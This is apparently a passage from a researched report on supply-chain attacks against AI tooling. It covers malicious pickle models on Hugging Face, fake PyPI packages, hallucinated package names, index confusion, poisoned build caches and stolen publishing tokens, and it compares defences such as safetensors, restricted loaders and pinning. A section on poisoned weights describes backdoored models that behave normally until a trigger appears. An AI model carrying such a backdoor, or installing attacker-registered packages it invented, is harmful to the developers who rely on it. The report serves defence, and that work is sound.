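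By early 2024, JFrog's scans of Hugging Face had found about 100 models with harmful payloads, excluding false alarms. But JFrog also reported that most "malicious" payloads, which typically opened the calculator, came from researchers and bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting security flaws.

JFrog's main example, `baller423/goober2`, was harder to classify. Loading it opened a reverse shell, which lets someone else type commands on the victim's machine, to an address on a South Korean research network. A similar model from another account carried a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine full of fake secrets to see what the operator would do, but the operator sent no commands and the connection ended after a day. JFrog suspected that the model was researchers' work, but objected that researchers shouldn't publish code that connects real victims to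 a real server.

The two models that ReversingLabs reported to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025 also contained reverse shells. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a new method. Both were compressed in the 7z format, which PyTorch's normal loading function can't open, so a developer who tried to load one that way would have got an error before the malicious code could run.

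Ali and Case provide the best count of malicious models for 2026. They tested 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May. All 41 malicious models were on Hugging Face, which supplied 105,000 of the total. They describe only two as real-world malware. Among the other 39 models, 31 have "poc" (proof of concept) or "bypass" in their names, and nine came from a single account.

One of the two real attacks, `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`, posed as a version of the Qwen2 language model. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained little more than a command to open a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case found it. The other, `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights`, posed as an add-on for a larger model. It collected environment variables and machine details and sent them to outside servers. It had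 no recorded downloads. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it, but the repository was still online in September.

Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models, again including two pieces of real-world malware. One had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, though it's unclear how many of those led to someone loading the model. A repository openly named `joblib-scanner-bypass-poc` had 192 downloads, more than the Qwen2 imitation, so some of the traffic probably comes from researchers and automatic scanners.

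The count of 41 is a minimum, because the testing system recorded a model as malicious only if it did something harmful on a Linux test machine. Ali and Case also ran several file scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, of which a manual review confirmed eight as malicious and found the other 557 to be false alarms. The testing system had caught five of the eight.

That false-alarm rate is a reason to be cautious about much larger totals. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, collected 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database listed as unsafe in January 2026. A model can be listed because a file uses a risky feature, so a listing doesn't show that anyone meant harm. But Nguyen and colleagues also found 3,757 of these models named in public code on GitHub. One of them, a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or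 negative, appeared in 449 projects and was the starting point for 24 other models. If an attacker took over a model like that, harmful code could reach many projects quickly.

The most visible attack of 2026 relied on a script rather than a model file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word. Its instructions told users to run `start.bat` or `loader.py`, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in May, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated that number.

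Blocking pickle files wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the victims ran the script themselves. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script, all from one account and falsely presented as versions of popular language models.

### A malicious model inside a PyPI package

Attackers have also put a malicious model inside an ordinary Python package. In May 2025 ReversingLabs found three packages on PyPI that posed as a toolkit for the AI services of Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud business: `aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk`, `ai-labs-snippets-sdk` and `aliyun-ai-labs-sdk`. None contained a working toolkit. They appeared on 19 May, stayed up for less than 24 hours and had about 1,600 downloads between them.

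Two of the packages included a PyTorch model. Importing either package ran its `__init__.py`, which loaded the model, and pickle instructions in the model then ran the attacker's code. `__init__.py` runs on import, and OSV's *MAL-2025-5094* (2025) also describes the model loading then, although ReversingLabs wrote that this happened "immediately upon installation". JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) reports that the code sent the data it collected to storage on Alibaba's own cloud, which made the traffic look less suspicious.

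This was a working attack, although nobody has published a victim count. The code took the user's name, the machine's network address and the contents of `.gitconfig`, a settings file that usually includes the developer's name and email address. It also looked up the victim's employer in the settings of AliMeeting, a video-conferencing program popular in China. ReversingLabs concluded that the likely targets were developers in China.

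The attackers didn't need a model to run code, because they could already run anything they liked from `__init__.py`. ReversingLabs thinks they used one because security tools were only starting to look for malicious code in model files. Advice about loading models safely is written for users who make the loading call themselves. Here the package made it, so its author could choose the least restrictive settings, and a user could have run a model without ever knowingly downloading one.

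### Poisoned weights

A model can also be dangerous even if its file runs no code. Someone who controls the training can teach a model to behave normally until a certain phrase or pattern appears in the input, and then give the answer the attacker wants. The email classifier, for example, could sort almost everything correctly but file any complaint containing a particular phrase under "no action needed". JFrog treats these backdoors separately from code that runs on loading.

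Malicious code in a model file and backdoors in its weights need different defences. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* notes that code analysis is poorly suited to finding backdoors in weights, since a backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. Converting a model to safetensors, a format that stores only the weights and their labels, leaves out any pickle instructions but copies the poisoned weights unchanged. Running the model on a machine with no keys and no network access limits what malicious code can steal, but the backdoored classifier would still misfile the complaints.

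TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model's calculation as a network of operations, and some of TensorFlow's standard operations can read and write files or send data to other machines. Ali and Case tested four published attacks that combine such operations. One attack read a private SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and sent it out while the model was making a prediction. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen a real attack of this kind.

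Poisoned weights can lead to code execution indirectly if another program runs the model's output. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor could suggest a harmful command, which would do damage only if the developer or the assistant's own software ran it.

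## Loading model weights without running code from the file

Weights are only numbers, so a program shouldn't have to run the publisher's code to read them. The most dependable solution is to save them in a format that holds no instructions, but this needs the publisher's cooperation. Otherwise, the user can open a pickle file with a loader that blocks any function not on an approved list. This works on existing files, though it rejects some harmless ones. The user can also scan the file and load it normally if the scanner finds nothing, but any malicious code the scanner misses will run.

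### The safetensors format

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to replace pickle for storing weights. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file has these parts, in this order:

1. Eight bytes that give the length of the header, with the least significant byte first.
2. The header, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For each tensor (a table of numbers), it gives the name, the type of number, the shape, and the positions where the tensor's bytes begin and end.
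3. The raw bytes of all the tensors.

Suppose a tiny email classifier computes scores for two topics from three numbers that describe an email. It needs a table of six weights and two biases, which are numbers added to the scores. Each number is a 32-bit value (`F32`) and takes four bytes, so the weights take 24 bytes and the biases eight. The header could be:

```json
{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
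```

This header is 120 bytes long, so the whole file takes up 8 + 120 + 32 = 160 bytes:

| Bytes in the file | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | the number 120 |
| 8–127 | the header |
| 128–151 | the six weights |
| 152–159 | the two biases |

The offsets count from the start of the tensor data, and the end offset is one past the tensor's last byte. To read `bias`, the loader adds 24 to 128 and reads the eight bytes starting at position 152. It never looks up or calls a function named in the file. The arithmetic is the same for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows part of its header, in which a tensor of 768 `F32` numbers runs from offset 223,154,176 to 223,157,248. That is 3,072 bytes, or four bytes per number.

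The loader also checks the header and rejects any over 100 megabytes, which could otherwise tie up the machine. The library's source code on docs.rs defines errors for offsets that don't cover all the data and for shapes so large that the size calculation overflows. The loader doesn't check the weights, which can include infinities and NaN (not-a-number) values.

A safetensors file can't hold Python objects, functions or layer definitions. The header can hold free text under the key `__metadata__`, but the loader treats it only as text. The example file contains no instruction to multiply by `weight` and then add `bias`. The code for that calculation usually comes from the transformers library, which selects it using the model's configuration file, but sometimes it comes from Python files in the model's repository.

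Speed also helped the format spread. A program can read one tensor without reading the rest of the file, which saves time when several graphics processors share a model. Hugging Face reports that loading the large language model BLOOM onto eight processors took 45 seconds with safetensors, down from ten minutes.

### What the security audit covered

In 2023 the AI organisations Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had the security company Trail of Bits audit the safetensors library. Two consultants spent a week on the audit, according to *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023). They reviewed the main library, written in Rust, and the code that connects it to Python. They also ran automated analysis tools and wrote tests that saved random tensors and loaded them again.

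A security review of safetensors produced ten findings, none of high severity. The most notable was that the loader ignored any data after the last tensor. A single file could therefore be both a valid safetensors model and a valid Keras model, so two programs could load different models from it. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject extra data and resolved nine of the ten findings in all. The remaining finding concerned tensors with no elements, which the loader has to accept because PyTorch produces them.

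EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but adds that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The audit was short and examined a single version from March 2023.

Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON because programs handle odd cases, such as duplicate names, differently. Hugging Face kept JSON and banned duplicate names, but warns in its documentation that some other programs may not enforce the ban. These programs could load different weights from the same file, though this wouldn't let the file run code.

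### Current defaults and how much pickle remains

The transformers library loads safetensors files if the repository has them, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*. Version 4 also saved models in the format by default but let users switch back to pickle. Version 5.0.0 removed that option, which alm0stsurely (2026) discovered when another tool's export function stopped working, as described in *The Breaking Change*. In April 2026, Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* called safetensors the default format for distributing models on its hub. It also announced work with the PyTorch team on using the format within PyTorch. For now, PyTorch's own `torch.save` function still writes pickle.

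If a repository has only pickle weights, transformers has to open them with PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`. A team can prevent this by downloading only the safetensors and configuration files and loading the model from that local copy.

Estimates of how common pickle still is depend on which models researchers count. Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9 percent of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3 percent.

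Most of the gap probably comes from the age of the models. Kellas and colleagues included older repositories, which can stay popular for years. They also identified pickle by file extension. Qin and colleagues checked doubtful files, but this ruled out only 580 of 10,125. New publishers seem to have largely moved to other formats, but users will keep encountering pickle for some time. The most popular pickle model in the newer sample, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

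### PyTorch's restricted loader

The `weights_only` option of `torch.load` makes PyTorch read the pickle instructions with its own, stricter reader. This reader accepts only functions and classes on an allowlist, rather than importing whatever module a file names. If someone saved the earlier `Greeting` object in a PyTorch checkpoint, the reader would stop with an error at the name `print`, before calling it.

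According to PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the original allowlist covered only basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with PyTorch's tensors and a few related classes. `weights_only` was off by default, so it protected only people who knew about it.

PyTorch turned on weights-only loading by default in version 2.6, except for callers who supply their own pickle module. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announcement cited an incident in which a ByteDance intern attacked large training runs by putting malicious code in model checkpoints. Checkpoints that contain only plain tensors should load as before. Files that hold a whole model as a Python object now fail to load by default, and NumPy arrays and some special tensors need the user's approval.

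When a file refers to a function or class that isn't on the allowlist, PyTorch shows an error with two ways to continue. The user can set `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can run arbitrary code, or add the missing item to the allowlist. Both options come with a warning to use them only if the source is trusted. Setting `weights_only=False` takes less work but removes all the protection. Adding one item is safer if the user knows what it does.

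Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only=True`. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 2.6.0 as the fix. Zhou points out in the advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, that PyTorch's documentation had called the option safe, so careful users were relying on it.

One of those users was vLLM, a program for serving language models. Its developers had fixed an earlier vulnerability by adding `weights_only=True`, but Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* explains that this didn't help anyone running vLLM with PyTorch older than 2.6. The transformers developers responded to the flaw with Cyrilvallez's *Force torch>=2.6 with torch.load to avoid vulnerability issue*, which made the library require PyTorch 2.6 or later before it calls `torch.load`.

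At least one call in transformers lacked that kind of protection. When the library resumes an interrupted training run, it reloads the random-number generator's state from a pickle file. OSV's *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) describes how it did this without setting `weights_only`, so a malicious checkpoint could run code on PyTorch versions before 2.6. The mistake was in transformers, but newer PyTorch versions prevent the attack by turning on `weights_only` by default.

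Teams should use at least PyTorch 2.6 and keep updating it. The permitted functions are complex code that processes untrusted data, and an attacker could exploit a bug in one of them. PyTorch's developers added the option's limitations to their security policy in October 2025, according to the history of *Serialization semantics*.

### PickleBall: an allowlist for each library

PyTorch's allowlist suits models made of plain tensors, but many libraries save more than that. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4 percent), at least one model needed a function that PyTorch's default list doesn't include. Some libraries switch the restriction off to load such models. The text-analysis library flair does this inside its own loading function, so its users may not know the protection is off.

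PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate allowlist for each library. An honest model file should need only the functions that rebuild the library's own model class. The library's source code defines that class, and the user already trusts the library enough to run it. PickleBall reads the source code and produces two lists, one of names that a file may import and one of functions that it may call:

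1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether the class has a `__reduce__` method.
3. If so, it adds the function that the method returns to both lists and puts the types of the function's arguments in the queue.
4. If not, it adds the class to the import list and puts its subclasses and the types of its attributes in the queue.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

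For example, a library might define a class `Model` with an attribute `weights` of class `Tensor`. The `__reduce__` method of `Tensor` returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall starts with `Model`, adds it to the import list and moves on to `Tensor`. There it finds `read_weights_to_tensor` and adds it to both lists. A malicious file can't use a function that runs shell commands, because that function is on neither list.

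PickleBall's analysis can miss functions that a model file uses, because Python lets programs add attributes to an object after creating it. When a file refers to an unlisted function, PickleBall therefore substitutes a placeholder that does nothing, and raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder. Many model files contain details of their training that nobody uses again, so the models still work.

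Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from Hugging Face, where scanners had already identified them, and the team built the other two. A benign model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same output as it did without restrictions.

| Tool | Approach | Malicious models stopped or flagged (of 84) | Benign models blocked or flagged (of 252) |
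|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | scanner that reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | scanner that loads the file and watches it | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | restricted loader | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | restricted loader | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall stopped every malicious model and loaded 201 of the benign ones, or 79.8 percent. PyTorch's loader also stopped every malicious model but loaded only 157 benign ones. The scanners blocked far fewer benign models but missed some malicious ones, even though scanners had originally found most of the malicious models. The scanners could do worse on malware that nobody has found yet.

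PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's loader comes from only a few libraries. PyTorch's loader opened none of the 95 models from flair, the speech library PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO, while PickleBall opened 46. PickleBall opened only 19 of the 63 YOLO models, mainly because those files refer to the same class by different names. It also failed on two other speech models that PyTorch's loader could open. For 11 of the 16 libraries, both loaders opened every model.

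PickleBall is fast enough to be practical. It took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, which has to be repeated only when the library changes, and added a median of 1.75 percent to loading time. But Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before their tool could analyse them. They also leave open whether an attacker could do harm by combining permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack. The same question applies to PyTorch's loader.

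### Why scanners miss files and raise false alarms

Most pickle scanners check a file without running it, by comparing the names of the functions it would use with a list. A scanner with a denylist flags any file that uses a function known to be dangerous, while one with an allowlist flags any file that uses a function not on its list of safe ones. According to Qin and colleagues, ModelScan uses a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on its hub, combines the two.

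A denylist for pickle can never be complete, because a pickle file can call a great many functions that can run a command, change a file or open a network connection, directly or through another function. The scanner's developers would have to find them all, including those in packages they have never heard of, and keep up with every new release. Researchers have got malicious files past scanners in use at the time.

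An allowlist avoids this problem but flags many harmless models. Qin and colleagues ran the scanners on 706 popular files that they considered benign. Fickling flagged 99.6 percent of those it could scan, and PickleScan flagged about a quarter. ModelScan flagged only 4.2 percent, but couldn't scan about three in ten of the files in the test. The benign files included all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe".

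Some functions don't belong clearly on either list. Certain image-recognition models need general-purpose Python functions that an attacker could also use, so a scanner has to check how the file uses them. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that does this by following the pickle instructions step by step without making the dangerous calls. In their own benchmark, it caught all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7 percent of 959 benign ones.

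Even that rate would mean about 700 false alarms for every 100,000 benign files. Real attacks are rare by comparison. Ali and Case found only 41 malicious models among 145,000. Someone would have to review each alarm, and a reviewer who sees mostly harmless files may start approving them without checking them properly.

In the newer sample, about a third of the 8,859 popular pickle files with a scan result had Hugging Face's "caution" label, which gives users little help in deciding whether to load a model. A scan is useful for rejecting obvious malware before it reaches a company's machines, but a clean result isn't a good reason to turn off the restricted loader.

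### "We use safetensors, so we are safe"

This claim is true only of the weights file. A model repository can store all its weights in safetensors and still include Python code, which transformers will run if the caller sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Safetensors also would not have stopped the 2026 attacks on transformers through a malicious configuration file and LightGlue models, because neither depended on the format of the weights.

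Pickle files can also remain in a repository next to the safetensors weights. Publishers often keep the old weights after converting them, for users with older software. Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. These files do nothing until someone opens them, but a developer who wants to repeat the training might well open them. A team that resumes training from someone else's checkpoint may also load pickle, as in the random-number flaw.

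Converting a pickle model to safetensors produces a file that can't run code, but the converter first has to load the pickle file, which could run code on that machine. Dahlgren and colleagues found this problem in the conversion script that came with safetensors, which called `torch.load` without restrictions. They couldn't rate its severity because they didn't know whether Hugging Face used the script on its own servers. Hugging Face resolved the finding by adding a warning and a confirmation message, but a user who confirmed would still run any malicious code in the file.

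A service that converts models for many people is at greater risk because it regularly opens files from strangers. An attacker who took it over could tamper with other people's models, and the altered files would still be valid safetensors files. Anyone converting a model should use the restricted loader on a disposable machine that has no keys or network access, and copy out only the finished file. For an important model, the team can also compare the tensors in the original and converted files, again on an isolated machine.

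### Pinning a model to a revision

By default, transformers loads the latest version on a repository's `main` branch. Even if a team has checked the repository's files, its next download may contain files that nobody on the team has seen.

Hugging Face keeps model repositories in git, a version-control system that gives each saved state, or commit, an identifier calculated from its contents. Hugging Face's *Models* explains that the `revision` option accepts a branch name, a tag or a commit identifier. Only the commit identifier fixes the contents, because the publisher can move a branch or a tag to different files. The developer with the email script could copy the identifier from the model's commit history and add it to the loading call:

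```python
classify = pipeline(
    "text-classification",
    model="some-lab/email-topics",
    revision="<full commit identifier>",
)
```

From then on, the script loads the same files from that repository. If someone later adds malicious code to `main`, the script won't load it. Hugging Face recommends pinning as an extra precaution for models with custom code, but pinning also protects against changed weights and configuration files.

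A pinned revision may already be malicious, so the team still has to check the files before pinning it. The pin covers only one repository. The `attn_implementation` option, for example, can fetch faster code for part of a model from a separate repository on the hub. That code needs its own pin, added after an `@` sign in the repository's name. When the publisher releases a new version, the team can compare the two commits, starting with the Python and configuration files, before updating the pin.

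## How malicious code gets into AI packages

An attacker's code must reach the victim's machine under a name the victim is willing to install before it can run at installation, start-up, import or loading. Most known attacks on AI packages took one of five routes, each of which gets past a different defence.

| Route | What the attacker must control | What it gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | a new PyPI project whose name resembles a real one or sounds plausible | everything that protects the real project, which the attacker never touches |
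| Index confusion | the correct name on a second package index | a careful check of the spelling |
| Workflow injection | commands that run inside the project's automatic build | trusted publishing, and review of the source code |
| Stolen publishing token | a secret that allows uploads to PyPI | source review and every check in the build, because the attacker uploads directly |
| Maintainer's account | the login of someone who may publish | the same checks, and the revoking of any single token |

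Trusted publishing lets a named build workflow upload to PyPI with a short-lived identity, so the project doesn't have to store a token. None of the five routes depends on a flaw in PyPI.

### Look-alike names

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name on PyPI and waits for people to mistype it. Mend.io, a security company, found more than 100 such packages early on 28 March 2024. Its article *Over 100 Malicious Packages Target Popular ML PyPi Libraries* gives "PyToich" and "Matplotltib" as examples. Each package had a `setup.py` that downloaded and ran further programs during installation. These programs stole passwords and access tokens, and tried to replace cryptocurrency wallet software with altered copies.

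An analyst at Austria's computer emergency team watched the same campaign from its start. CERT.at's *Hobby hunter notes* (2024) dates the first package to about 18:00 on 26 March. The attacker spent the next two and a half hours uploading new versions, apparently by trial and error, until the malware was complete. PyPI removed the package soon after 21:00, and the attacker responded by uploading many new ones. The early packages had names unlikely to attract downloads, such as "insanepackagev1434", but later ones used misspellings of popular packages. By the time PyPI stopped accepting new users and projects in the early hours of 28 March, the attacker had created more than 500 packages.

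The attacker seems to have targeted popular packages in general, some of which AI developers install. Mend.io's description of this as an attack on machine-learning libraries is only partly right, because its examples include Matplotlib, which draws charts, and Selenium, which controls web browsers. CERT.at's list includes misspellings of requests and colorama, which all kinds of Python programs use.

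The analyst at CERT.at also thought the campaign had little chance of success, because a replaced install command is one of the first things package reviewers look for. Refusing source distributions would also have stopped it. Look-alike names have outlasted these crude methods, though. Corgea (2026) lists packages from 9 June 2026 called `openai-mcp`, `langchain-core-mcp` and `tiktoken-mcp`. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software. Each package adds this fashionable suffix to a real project's name instead of misspelling it, so a developer who knows the project could easily believe it publishes such a package.

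### Names that coding models invent

A coding model may write a program that imports a package that doesn't exist but has a plausible name. If an attacker registers that name, a developer who then follows the model's instructions will install the attacker's package. Some people call this slopsquatting. Checking for spelling mistakes doesn't help, because the developer has copied the name correctly.

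*We Have a Package for You!*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper by Spracklen and colleagues, measured how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the recommended packages existed. The average share that did not exist was at least 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for openly available models. The models invented 205,474 different names. To exploit this, an attacker needs to know which names will come up again. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43 percent of those names came back in all ten repetitions.

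The study tested models such as GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama, which much stronger models have since replaced, so its percentages can't be applied to the models of late 2026. Today's coding agents also run the install command themselves and can correct a package name when pip reports that it doesn't exist. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no sign of a mistake.

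One experiment showed that people install packages under names that AI models invented. In 2024 Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security reported that models kept recommending `huggingface-cli`, although Hugging Face's command-line tool comes in a package with a different name. Lanyado had registered the invented name on PyPI with an empty package, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. An Alibaba research project had copied the wrong name into its installation instructions.

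### The right name on the wrong index

Pip can install packages from indexes other than PyPI. Large AI libraries often need different builds for different graphics processors, and the labels on wheels can't express all the differences. Projects therefore set up their own indexes and have users add them to pip's configuration (Stufft, 2023, *PEP 708*). This makes AI developers more likely than most to install from several indexes at once.

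PyTorch kept its nightly builds, which are automatic daily test versions, on its own package index. The Linux builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch published only there. The name was unregistered on PyPI until December 2022, when someone registered it and uploaded a malicious package.

Pip chose the impostor because of how it looks for files. Stufft describes the usual procedure:

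1. Pip lists all the files for the requested name on all the indexes the user has configured.
2. If the user has a lock file or another list of approved hashes, pip removes the files that don't match.
3. It removes files for other operating systems or versions of Python.
4. It picks the best match from what is left, whichever index it came from.

PyTorch (2022) stated that PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes. According to Stufft, no index has precedence, and the installer treats all the files as if they came from one place. It usually picks the highest version number, and an attacker can choose any number.

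The impostor torchtriton package was available from 25 to 30 December. It contained a program that collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The program ran only when something imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so many people who installed the package probably never ran it. Computing's *PyTorch admins warn of malicious 'torchtriton' dependency* reports more than 2,300 downloads in a week.

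The impostor's PyPI page said the package was meant to discover this kind of vulnerability. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Even if that is true, the uploader did not need people's private keys to run a harmless test.

PyTorch closed the gap for one package by renaming its dependency to pytorch-triton and registering a dummy package under that name on PyPI. Stufft's proposal would have closed it for all packages by making installers stop with an error when they find a name on two indexes, unless the indexes declare that both projects are the same. The proposal was provisionally accepted for three years, then failed because final acceptance required working versions in PyPI, pip and a second index, and not all of these were delivered. Users still have to protect themselves, for example with hashes, which the installer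 checks in step 2, before it chooses between the files.

### Injecting code into the build

Many open-source projects publish through GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's tests and releases on GitHub's machines. A file in the repository describes each workflow, including the event that starts it. The event can be something a stranger does, such as proposing a change or leaving a comment. If the workflow inserts the stranger's text into a command, the stranger can run code on the machine running the workflow.

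In December 2024 an attacker used this method against Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images with YOLO models:

1. On 4 December the attacker proposed two changes to an Ultralytics repository. The names of the branches that held the changes contained commands.
2. An automatic workflow started with the privileges of the main repository. It inserted the branch name into a command line, and the runner carried out the attacker's commands.
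3. These commands planted altered files in the build cache, where workflows store files for later runs.
4. The project's real publishing workflow restored the cache, built a package that contained the attacker's code, and uploaded it to PyPI. This happened for versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42.

Nesbitt (2026) adds that Ultralytics had fixed the same flaw in August 2024 and reintroduced it ten days after publishing the warning about it.

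Reviewing the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the malicious code, because it was added during the build. Trusted publishing didn't block the upload either, because it came from the workflow that PyPI was configured to trust. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) concludes from the signed publishing records that this workflow did not use a stored token. Nesbitt writes that it did, but PyPI's staff could check the records directly.

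The code in those two versions installed a cryptocurrency miner. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the code ran when a program created a YOLO model object, so a test that only imported the package would have missed it. Users noticed the problem before any scanner did. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes one user reporting that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another reporting that the processor was running at 100 percent. Google's notebook service Colab banned some users for suspected abuse because the miner was running in their notebooks.

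Ultralytics published two clean versions, but on 7 December the attacker uploaded two more malicious ones, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. This time the attacker used a publishing token that the workflow could still access, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Both versions ran code on import. Version 8.3.45 collected environment variables, and Schulz and colleagues examined some of the traffic. The first 100 messages from Linux machines arrived within 43 seconds. Each machine sent two, so they came from about 50 machines, 44 of them GitHub Actions runners. These runners install packages automatically, so a warning that a person has to read would come far too late to protect them.

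A similar attack in May 2026 compromised both mistralai, Mistral AI's Python library, and guardrails-ai, a package that checks the output of language models. The malicious mistralai release was version 2.4.6. According to Nesbitt, the attacker again got in through a stranger's proposed change and a poisoned cache, but this time the cached code waited for the publishing job to run and took the job's short-lived identity from the runner's memory. Trusted publishing therefore gave the attacker a credential to steal. Nesbitt also mentions that mistralai had a stored token, so it's unclear which credential the attacker used for that package.

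Nesbitt estimated how many other projects are open to such attacks by running zizmor, a tool that checks workflow files for known mistakes, on the GitHub repositories behind PyPI packages in May 2026. It found both a dangerous trigger and a cache that a less trusted job could poison in 1,348 repositories. This is an upper limit, because zizmor doesn't check protective settings kept outside the workflow files. But its warnings can be accurate. In April, a stranger's comment on the elementary-data project led to a malicious release within ten minutes, and zizmor had flagged the line the attacker exploited three weeks earlier.

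The fix is usually simple. A job without publishing rights can build the package. A separate publishing job should then only fetch the finished package and upload it, without restoring caches.

### Stolen tokens and accounts

An attacker who has a project's publishing token can upload malicious versions without access to its build system. On 19 May 2026 someone uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, Microsoft's Python library for long-running jobs on its Azure cloud. The library had over 400,000 downloads a month. Although it isn't an AI library, the malware looked for the settings files of AI coding tools, along with cloud keys and password managers.

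Kurmi (2026), in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, concluded that the attacker must have uploaded the files directly to PyPI. Microsoft's workflow publishes a version only after someone adds a version tag to the repository, but on 19 May there were no new tags and the workflow didn't run. A direct upload requires a publishing token or the account of someone who may publish, and Kurmi could not determine which the attacker used.

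The attacker had replaced the copyright notice at the top of `__init__.py` with a few lines that downloaded the malware's main program. In Kurmi's test, `pip install` made only normal connections, but importing the package started the malware, which was collecting credentials in less than four seconds. The attacker put this code in one file in the first version, two in the second and five in the third, so that it would run whichever part of the library a program imported first. On machines that appeared to be in Israel or Iran, the malware also had a one-in-six chance of deleting every file it could.

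Amazon's scanning service published a warning 28 minutes after the attacker uploaded the first version. The attacker then uploaded two more, and Microsoft confirmed more than an hour later that all three had been withdrawn.

Kurmi argues that trusted publishing would have prevented direct uploads with a token. The second round at Ultralytics shows that the project must also revoke its old token, because PyPI lets a project use both methods. Nesbitt found that about 22 percent of the roughly 56,000 repositories using the standard publishing workflow had switched to trusted publishing, which leaves about 44,000 with a stored token.

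Control of a maintainer's account gives an attacker more than a stolen token does, because the attacker can create new tokens. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2025) describes an email phishing campaign that July in which four people gave away their logins. The attackers created two tokens and published two malicious versions of num2words, a package that writes numbers out as words. PyPI had required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024, so the attackers evidently got past it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends hardware keys, which resist phishing.

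An attacker with one stolen token can publish malicious versions of several packages. In the Hades attacks of June 2026, someone published malicious versions of many scientific and AI packages. The Hacker News (2026) lists 37 wheels from 19 packages in one group, including pantheon-agents, which builds AI agents for research. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h*, the attacker used a stolen long-lived token and also compromised other packages by the same maintainer. The project's source repository contained no malicious code.

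Another group included ensmallen and embiggen, two libraries for machine learning on graphs. Raj (2026) reports in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* that six packages appeared in under a minute on 8 June, and estimates that the attacker needed the tokens of only two or three people.

Sources disagree on how the Hades code starts. The Hacker News and the pantheon-agents advisory report that the wheels in the larger group used a startup hook. OSV's *Malicious code in pantheon-agents (PyPI)* (2026) says that the code runs on import, but the entry is labeled as only a summary. For the group that includes ensmallen, The Hacker News describes a disguised line in `__init__.py`, but Raj found that file unchanged and the trigger inside a compiled extension module, where a reviewer who reads only Python files would miss it.

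### The record since 2022

The best-documented cases are these. For Xinference, a program for running open models, nobody has confirmed how the attacker was able to publish.

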